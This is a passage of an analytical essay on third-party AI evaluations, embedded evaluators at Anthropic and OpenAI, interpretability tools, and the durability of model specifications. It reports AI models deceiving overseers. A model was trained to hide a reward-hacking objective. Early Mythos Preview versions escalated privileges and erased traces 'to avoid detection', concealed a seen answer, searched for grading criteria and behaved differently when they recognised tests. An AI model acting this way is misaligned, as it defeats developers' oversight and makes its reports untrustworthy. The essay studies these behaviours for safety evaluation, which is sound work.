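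That evidence is often thin. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares company reports with STREAM, a reporting standard to which METR contributed. Counting criteria met at least partly, OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Without knowing how a company ran a test, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* suggests weak elicitation in one case, where Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

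Even well-run tests are falling behind the models. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, after an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level. METR can still say that a model is very capable, but not how much more capable it is than its predecessor, and a policy that depends on small warning steps needs that comparison. Longer tasks take months to build, and calibrating them takes many hours of skilled people's time. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had already warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them.

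Test results also may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that making results informative outside the specific settings of the test is very difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to many agents working together.

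### What METR says it is trying to do

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It wants governments and the public, as well as companies, to use this evidence, so it would not count the number of companies with policies as its main result. It particularly worries that people could lose control of very capable systems, either because nobody sees the danger coming or because those who do fail to act together.

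This strategy can succeed even if companies ignore METR's advice. One person familiar with it has described the hope that political will to act on AI may one day be much greater, and that METR could then help make the response better informed. METR could also help ensure that serious incidents become public and are properly analysed. On this view, an evaluation that doesn't stop a release may still be useful years later if it has trained people and established facts that a government needs.

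Some of METR's recent work is closer to this aim than to its original tests. In 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research then spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and found more weaknesses. METR also helps the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and its president testified to the US Senate in September. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

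These projects all depend on the access companies give them. A company can also restrict what a tester publishes without restricting the test itself. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version of the model without its usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

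In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this by giving evaluators "employee-like access". Executives of both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that called for independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

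METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer to the promise. Anthropic announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, so evaluators seem to have gained by holding out.

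OpenAI announced four pilots with more limited terms on 16 November. They involve METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour and evaluations) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
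| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
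| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal computations during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". The published terms support his criticism, although his firing gives him an obvious grievance.

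Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to embed them. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. ARC Evals had asked for such outside checks in 2023. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of it.

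Apollo Research did secure one useful protection. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means, but it can report a refusal to confirm. Readers of Apollo's findings should therefore be able to see where OpenAI denied the evaluators access, which they couldn't learn from the few paragraphs on ARC Evals that OpenAI published with GPT-4.

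## Has early interpretability research paid off in companies' safety checks?

In September 2025, Anthropic for the first time examined a model's internal computations as part of a safety assessment before release. Anthropic later said that this analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model's awareness of being tested had increased dramatically. Testers can't reliably detect this awareness from a model's answers. Anthropic adopted the method five years after the research programme behind it began.

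### From circuits to sparse autoencoders

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described how the parts of an image-recognition network fit together. Some of its neurons, the simple units that make up a network, responded to curves, and others to car windows or wheels. By following the connections, the researchers could see how the network combined the neurons for windows and wheels to detect cars. They called such a group of connected neurons a circuit. But some neurons responded to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and nobody could say what such a neuron represented.

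In 2022, Olah's team at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. A model can represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons. A hundred neurons can hold only 100 completely independent patterns, but many more that overlap slightly. The overlap rarely causes trouble because most concepts are absent from any given sentence. The model can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, but people can't identify them by looking at one neuron at a time.

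A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the patterns again. Its input x is the list of activations, the numbers that the model computes at one point while it processes a piece of text. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

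The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each x from only a few of them. In its main 2023 experiment, Anthropic decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Researchers then read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and guessed what it stood for, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

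Two groups published this method for language models within about three weeks of each other. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large companies, posted their paper in mid-September 2023, and Anthropic published its own in early October. If either group had stopped, the other would still have published nearly the same method with almost no delay.

But both groups came from the same small field, so their work is weak evidence of what companies would have done without the safety community. In its 2022 work on superposition, Anthropic had already suggested this kind of decomposition as a way to undo it. Lee Sharkey, senior author on the outside paper, had reported early results in December 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety startup.

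Better evidence comes from a less famous 2021 paper, in which Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a close relative of the method to BERT, an earlier language model. Its co-authors included Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Bruno Olshausen, who had helped invent the underlying mathematics in the 1990s to explain vision in the brain. People with no particular interest in AI catastrophe therefore had much of the idea two years earlier. No company is known to have built a safety check or a product on that paper. The idea did not depend on safety researchers, but the effort to make it work on large models may have. Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published large sparse autoencoders of their own within about two months.

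### A hidden objective and four teams

Finding features is useful for safety only if it helps someone discover what is hidden in a model. In the best-known test of this, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* dates to March 2025, the company trained a model to have a hidden objective and had people try to find it.

The objective was to please reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted it. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act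 on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that define it, and all three found the objective. Two of them used sparse autoencoders, while the third was not allowed to and searched the training data instead. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as most outside testers do, and did not find the objective.

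The game is a good argument for giving embedded evaluators access to weights and training data. It is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders, because one team succeeded without them. When Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, they could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. In a later repeat of the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder only on generic data, and it did not reliably help the agents, regardless of which other tools they had.

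If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data would probably not include a paper describing that goal for an investigator to find. The original game also involved only one model. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, so a tool is less likely to look good because of one lucky case.

### Google DeepMind's disappointment

In the same month as the auditing game, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had disappointed it on a practical task. The team wanted to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including kinds of request that the detector had not seen in training. It compared detectors built on sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a much simpler tool. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

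score = w·x + b

Researchers train the ordinary probe on labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless requests. This probe did better, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had earlier aimed to reverse-engineer models more or less completely, but in December 2025 it recommended that interpretability researchers start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on it, and use the simplest method that works.

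The two results of March 2025 are compatible. If a company already knows what it wants to detect and has examples, a probe is accurate and takes little compute. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help when nobody knows what to look for, which is the harder problem and the one that matters for hidden goals. The failed repeat of the audit counts against sparse autoencoders more than DeepMind's result does, because they were meant to be good at discovery.

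### The fastest transfer claimed so far

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Discussing this card, the forum post *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* notes that a paper on "activation oracles" came out on 17 December 2025, and that Anthropic was using a tool based on it within four months. The post draws the hopeful conclusion that the right discovery by outsiders might reach the most advanced models within weeks.

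An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with two copies of the same model. They run one copy on some text and save its activations. They then give the other copy a question, with a few placeholder words in front of it, and add the saved activations to its own at those positions. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the new value is

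h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes v the same size as h, wherever v comes from. Training uses about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the first copy received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some are requests for the words just before or after the saved activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, having the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is" worked better than the oracles, and this requires no interpretability. The oracles were also often wrong, and usually gave an answer even when they had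 little evidence.

Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic, which weakens the case that this was a transfer from outside. Three of them, Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, ran the experiments on a Claude model. The fourth, Samuel Marks, supervised the project jointly with Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI. Karvonen, who led the work, was a fellow at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Outsiders did most of the work, but Anthropic could learn about it before the paper was published.

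Anthropic's tool also worked differently. Anthropic called it an "activation oracle" in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but by April had renamed it an "activation verbalizer" to distinguish its training method from that of Karvonen and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente invented the method while on Anthropic's own fellowship programme, and he, Kantamneni and Ong were lead authors on the May paper that described it. Anthropic had used the method in two safety assessments before publicly explaining how it worked. The forum post's other examples, emotion vectors and persona vectors, were also Anthropic's own research.

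The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim. Donors paid for part of the December project, and researchers at Berkeley had introduced its question-and-answer format in 2024. A company took up this line of research quickly because its own staff were already working on it with outsiders. That is encouraging for people who can collaborate with a company, but much less so for someone who publishes a paper and hopes a company will read it.

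### How the verbalizer works, and what it found

An oracle learns from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the correct answer to a question like "What is this model hiding?" The verbalizer avoids this problem by training with a second model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

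This goal doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries to start them off with plain language, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents the readable text as the main advantage over older tools, whose results trained researchers have to interpret.

One experiment suggests that the verbalizer's texts reflect something real in the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a hungry rabbit, and at the end of the first line the verbalizer's text already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match.

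The best-known findings come from early versions of Mythos Preview. In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. The verbalizer described this step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model was told not to look at the answer to a problem but saw it by accident. It submitted that number without disclosing that it had seen it, and widened its margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

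The system card doesn't support the forum post's claim that none of this was present in the model's written reasoning. The model called its first plan "sneaky" and reasoned openly that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have become suspicious from the text alone. The verbalizer added evidence that the model was hiding its actions on purpose, as did sparse autoencoder features linked to concealment and manipulation, which were active at the same moments.

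The verbalizer probably added more in detecting test awareness, which often doesn't show in the model's written text. Anthropic used it in automated audits of Mythos Preview, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing, and found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns. In most of those turns, the model did not mention it. In about 2,700 turns of real use inside the company, there were only seven such cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier version, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, so ordinary tests may make the model look slightly safer than it is.

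### When the explanation is wrong

The verbalizer's output also includes made-up claims, which researchers call confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the output named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore gives weight to a concept only when it appears consistently in the verbalizer's output.

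These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which is a serious limit. Nobody can look up whether a model meant to avoid suspicion. For test awareness, the researchers relied on indirect evidence. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, the verbalizer's output showed the same amount of awareness or less. But on Mythos Preview, results from a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. On a blackmail test with Opus 4.6, the verbalizer detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed in its response, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response.

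*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer as any intelligent reader would. It would then look accurate without revealing anything beyond the text. The secret-word tests partly address this because the word never appears in the text, but many other tests don't address it.

The verbalizer also takes too much computing for Anthropic to run it on every step of training, because it writes roughly 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each activation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders for the broad search. It chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating, regularly sampled transcripts from training, and flagged those in which a feature was unusually active. AI models sorted the results, and people read the most worrying. In one flagged transcript, the model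 searched through files for the grading criteria of its task. Anthropic says it fixed some training problems that it found this way. DeepMind had found sparse autoencoders disappointing, but a year later Anthropic was regularly using them for this large-scale search.

### Would customers have paid for this research?

Customers paid for explanations long before 2024, as the sceptic in the effective altruism dispute would expect. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. Academics developed general tools for such explanations, including LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and startups sold products built on similar ideas. These tools estimate how much each input, such as income or a missed payment, affected a decision. They mostly do this by changing the inputs and watching the output, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

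Demand for tools that look inside models became clear after 2024. Goodfire, founded that year, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. One of its customers, the Japanese technology company Rakuten, uses sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information in messages. But Goodfire's chief scientist had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team, and Sharkey later joined the company. Investors were funding something that early researchers had already shown to be possible, so we can't conclude from their interest that customers would have created the field without that earlier research.

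The difference between companies, already cited as evidence against the sceptic, also appears in their staffing. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none at Meta or xAI. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and may have missed some teams. Still, the pattern is consistent with interpretability spreading more through people than through customers' requests.

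The sceptic has a stronger case when the same tool serves both safety and the product. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, a bug any company would want to fix. The verbalizer's texts showed that the model was treating one user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and this led Anthropic to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Companies also want to monitor misuse with little extra computation, and a probe can reuse activations that the model has already computed. In January 2026, DeepMind reported that its research on probes had informed misuse detectors running in Gemini.

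But customers and safety checks need different things from an explanation. A lender wants to know why the model turned down one applicant, and can usually assume that the model is not trying to mislead anyone. A safety check has to work even if the model is misleading its developer, and often has to find a problem that nobody has identified. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle worked for one problem that customers care about, invented facts, but that simply asking a model also did well. Commercial demand would probably have produced probes and debugging tools, but it gives companies much less reason to plant a hidden objective in a model and have four teams look for it.

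### Which tools were ready in time?

Early safety research gave companies almost no head start in using probes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes in 2016 as a way to study what each layer of a network represents, and a company that wanted a misuse detector in 2025 could have learned the method from a machine learning textbook. Safety researchers did show, however, that probes could catch some deliberately deceptive models.

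Sparse autoencoders are the best case for starting early. Anthropic took almost two years to get from its 2023 paper to its first internal check of a model before release. A company that started only in 2025, when its models began to recognise tests, might have had nothing comparable until late 2026 or 2027, though AI research agents and the published work of academics like Yun could have sped it up. A reasonable guess is that starting early gave a lead of one to two years, nearly all of it after the checks were needed. Companies made modest gains in that time. Anthropic corrected some of its training and learned to distrust some of its test results, but it has not reported delaying a release because of a sparse autoencoder's results.

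Anthropic built the verbalizer roughly when it needed one, and somebody else would soon have built one if it hadn't. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method while Anthropic was developing its own. Early interpretability research mainly helped Anthropic judge whether to believe the verbalizer's explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with sparse autoencoder features, traced some of the same behaviour with tools descended from the circuits research, and used the model from the 2025 auditing game as their hardest test. Without that earlier research, Anthropic would still have had fluent explanations of its models in 2026, but far fewer ways to identify false ones.

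## Can early work decide which model specification becomes the standard?

A list of rules for a chatbot is quick and easy to write, so early work on model specifications is unlikely to bring them into use years sooner. It is more likely to matter through path dependence. If later specifications follow the first ones, the people who shaped the first drafts may also affect the behavior of much more powerful models.

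### How a small lead can decide a market

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how a small early lead can decide which option wins, even when everybody chooses sensibly. In its model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it.

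With n_A users of A and n_B users of B, the values might be:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| People who prefer B | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first, people follow their own tastes. But suppose A happens to reach six users while B has three. The next person who prefers B gets 14 from A and 13 from B, so she picks A. Once either technology leads by three users, everyone picks it and the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that the lead must exceed the difference in taste divided by the value of one extra user. Here that is 2 ÷ 1, so the lead must exceed two. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses a table in which it takes ten new users to add one point, so the lead there must exceed 20.

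If people who are exactly torn between A and B follow their own taste, A's chance of winning with a lead of d users is (3 + d)/6, which is 50% at the start, 67% with a lead of one and 83% with a lead of two. On average, the contest is decided after nine people have chosen. Winning over a single user therefore matters a lot at the beginning but hardly at all later. When A is ten users ahead, B would have to improve by more than eight points to attract even the people who like it best.

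The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains one point for every ten users. B starts at 4 but gains three points for every ten. If the first 30 users all chose B, it would be the better choice for everyone after them, but each newcomer picks the technology that is worth more at the time, which is always A.

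### The dispute over QWERTY

The usual example of an early design becoming the standard is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts how Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his early typewriter partly to stop its metal arms from jamming, and how Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs that did not jam were appearing. One had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

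In the late 1880s, people began to learn touch typing, and the first courses taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. By the mid-1890s, QWERTY had become the standard. David gives three causes: the typist's skill and the machine had to match, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. Manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

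David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the cost of retraining typists on a rival keyboard, patented by August Dvorak in 1932, was recovered within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak's keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at no more than 2–6%.

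Liebowitz and Margolis later objected more generally that if people can see that one option will be better in the long run, somebody can profit by getting them to choose it. In the example where B starts badly, B's owner could sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. An inferior standard should therefore survive only where switching costs more than it is worth. Puffert replies that people usually lack this foresight when a technology is new. He also points out that the two never answered David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win.

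David has the better explanation of why everyone uses QWERTY, but his critics argue more convincingly that it does its users little harm. A specification could likewise last for decades without being bad, so evidence that early choices persist is not enough to show that they do harm.

### A market with a handful of buyers

Arthur assumed an unlimited supply of adopters who couldn't wait, change their minds or promote a technology for profit. But only a few companies train frontier models, and each can rewrite its specification whenever it likes. Arthur noted that one option is no longer certain to win when the number of adopters is limited. Two options can also share a market if the benefit of extra users levels off.

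Suppose five companies choose between two kinds of specification, with the numbers in the table above. The fourth company would go against its own preference only if the first three had all made the same choice, which happens one time in four. Otherwise all five follow their own preferences.

It is also unclear how much a company gains when its rivals use the same specification. A railway needs its neighbours to use the same gauge so that trains can run on both networks. Software firms that use several AI models would find it convenient if they all refused the same requests, but can cope if they differ. Arthur's model is therefore a poor guide to competition between AI companies. David's other causes of lock-in, parts that must fit together and investments that are hard to undo, are more relevant here because they can operate inside a single company.

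### From Sparrow's rules to Claude's constitution

DeepMind's 2022 research chatbot, Sparrow, had 23 written rules, including not to make threats and not to pretend to be human. Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and their colleagues wrote them after studying research on the harms of language models and consulting experts. Volunteers tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and the researchers used people's judgments of whether it had broken the rule to train a model to predict violations. They then trained Sparrow both to avoid violations and to give answers people preferred. After this training, people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The work came from safety researchers, and DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product.

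In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced much of the human judging with written principles and an AI judge. The training had two stages:

1. **Learning from its own corrections.** The researchers gave harmful requests to a model that they had trained only to be helpful, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They showed it one principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and asked it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. After several rounds of this, they trained a model to imitate the final answers.
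2. **Learning from an AI judge.** The new model wrote two answers to each request. Another model, shown a randomly chosen principle, estimated which answer fitted it better. The researchers trained a reward model on these estimates, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score.

Bai and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems that might one day outperform people, and they wanted to make the rules of training easier to read. They also had the practical aim of improving on Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often avoided sensitive questions altogether. They used the new method to train the model to explain its objections, which customers would want too.

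The exact principles seem to have mattered less than the method. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and changing the number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the model was. In 2023, Bai and other researchers at Anthropic found that a single instruction to do what is best for humanity worked fairly well for large models, though detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

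Anthropic published the principles behind its Claude chatbot in May 2023. It had taken some of them from the United Nations' declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules DeepMind had published for Sparrow less than eight months earlier. This is the clearest known case of one company using a rival's early work on specifications.

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. Joanne Jang, who led its product work on model behaviour, helped to write it. OpenAI said it had based parts of the document on instructions it already used for human feedback, and planned to give the Spec to researchers and the people who label training data. OpenAI had a stronger commercial need for such a document than DeepMind, because it had a very popular product, users who complained that the product was biased or refused too much, and many reviewers who needed consistent instructions.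 Some of the Spec's rules also came from safety concerns, such as the rule against helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was mostly a list of one-sentence principles, but the January 2026 version ran to more than 20,000 words and explained the company's reasons to the model. Its main author was Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the work on Claude's character. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky contributed. Most of them had worried about advanced AI for years before Anthropic had a product. The document puts support for human oversight above Claude's other values, and it also gives a lot of space to being useful to paying customers. Anthropic was already training on a version of it in 2025, when a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages and Askell confirmed the document was real.

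### Would companies have written them anyway?

A company that pays people to judge its model's answers has to tell them what a good answer is. OpenAI published some of its instructions for reviewers in February 2023, more than a year before the Model Spec. When training GPT-4, it also had an AI model grade answers against written rubrics, a method that resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI. Three companies described ways of training models against written rules between September 2022 and March 2023. Their work was not fully independent, because former OpenAI staff had helped to build both Sparrow and Claude. Even so, the need for instructions was so obvious that, without the early researchers, companies would probably have written them no more than a year later.

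A purely commercial company might have kept its instructions private, however. Publication has several benefits that a company's customers might not pay for. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* points out that if a company publicly promises to give a model no secret loyalties, an employee who discovers it training one in can show that it has broken its word. Publication also helps outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is deliberate or a failure of training. Researchers argued for a long time about whether Anthropic had intended certain behaviour in Claude 3 Opus, and Forethought thinks that publishing the training target would have prevented much of this debate.

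A purely commercial document would probably also have included less about situations that no customer had yet met, such as a model having the chance to resist being shut down. The early safety researchers' influence is easier to see in those passages than in the rules against insults or bad medical advice, which any company with a reputation to protect would have written.

### Why early specifications might stick

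Companies present their specifications as temporary. OpenAI's is meant to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), written by James Tillman for Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, argues that specifications may last much longer. It identifies four sources of inertia.

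Companies often train a new model on successful answers and reasoning from its predecessor. In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the cases where it thought about cheating but did not cheat. A second model trained on this reasoning still became more inclined to cheat. In another experiment, a model's liking for something passed to a second model even though an AI filter had been told what to look for and remove. Models can also learn from what people write about AI online. Training on stories of AI misbehaviour makes a model behave worse, although later training removes most of the effect.

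These experiments show that a tendency can pass between models without anyone intending it, but not that a whole set of values does. Forethought expects companies to have little trouble changing narrow, easily noticed behaviour, because they can add training data that teaches the opposite. It expects more trouble with general attitudes, which are harder to define and test.

The second source is the company itself. Lawyers, engineers, safety staff and executives have to agree on a specification, and nobody is keen to reopen the argument. The training process may also depend on the document's general style, which would make it hard for Anthropic to move to strict rules and for OpenAI to move to broad judgments of character. Billions of conversations have exposed the faults of a model trained on the current specification, while a model trained on a new one could fail in unknown ways. The people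 who wrote the specification may also be proud of it. Forethought offers no measurements for any of this and relies on how large organisations usually behave.

Forethought worries most about a period when AI systems improve their successors very quickly. If a model's abilities doubled every week for two or three months, the people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make and might keep the old specification because that seemed safe. AI could help them rewrite it, but Forethought gives two reasons for doubt. First, AI may be better at research with a clear measure of success than at deciding what a good specification is. Second, people who suspect the AI of working against them would be unwise to let it choose its own rules.

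Customers are the third source of resistance to changing a specification. They get used to how a model behaves, and software firms build products that rely on its refusals. A firm that relies on its current model to decline dangerous requests would need to add its own filters if it switched to a model that didn't. Forethought compares this with technical standards such as website error codes, which are hard to change because so much other software depends on them.

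Forethought's main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI found difficult to drop because many people liked its personality. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests delayed the change by about six months. Customers also can't defend a model's behaviour in situations they have never encountered, and Forethought accepts that the most important uses of AI may not have begun.

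Public expectations are the fourth source. If people come to expect impartial AI, a company that makes its model loyal to a politician or to its chief executive will face an outcry. Forethought gives this as a hypothetical and says the size of the effect is undetermined. The effect could grow if fewer companies train leading models, or shrink if more do and people get used to variety.

Something close to the hypothetical case happened in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Within about a week, xAI told the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The public evidently already expected chatbots to be somewhat independent, and strongly enough to change a company's behaviour. But that expectation didn't have to come from a specification,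 since people have long disliked biased sources of information.

### The case that competition will wash out early choices

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) think that deciding how AI systems should behave is among the most valuable work people can do. They also consider the strong objection that whatever a company writes today will make little difference in the end.

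The objection is that a company's choice of specification may matter little, for two reasons. First, companies compete for customers, public approval and government contracts, so they may all end up with models that are very helpful, refuse little and perhaps flatter their users. Or they may let each customer choose a personality, which would make the company's own choice matter less. Second, people tell AI systems what to do. Someone determined to seize power can ignore a model's advice, split a plan into harmless-looking tasks or retrain the model. Even at a company run almost entirely by AI, human leaders could set the priorities and test whether the models followed them.

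MacAskill and Davidson give four replies.

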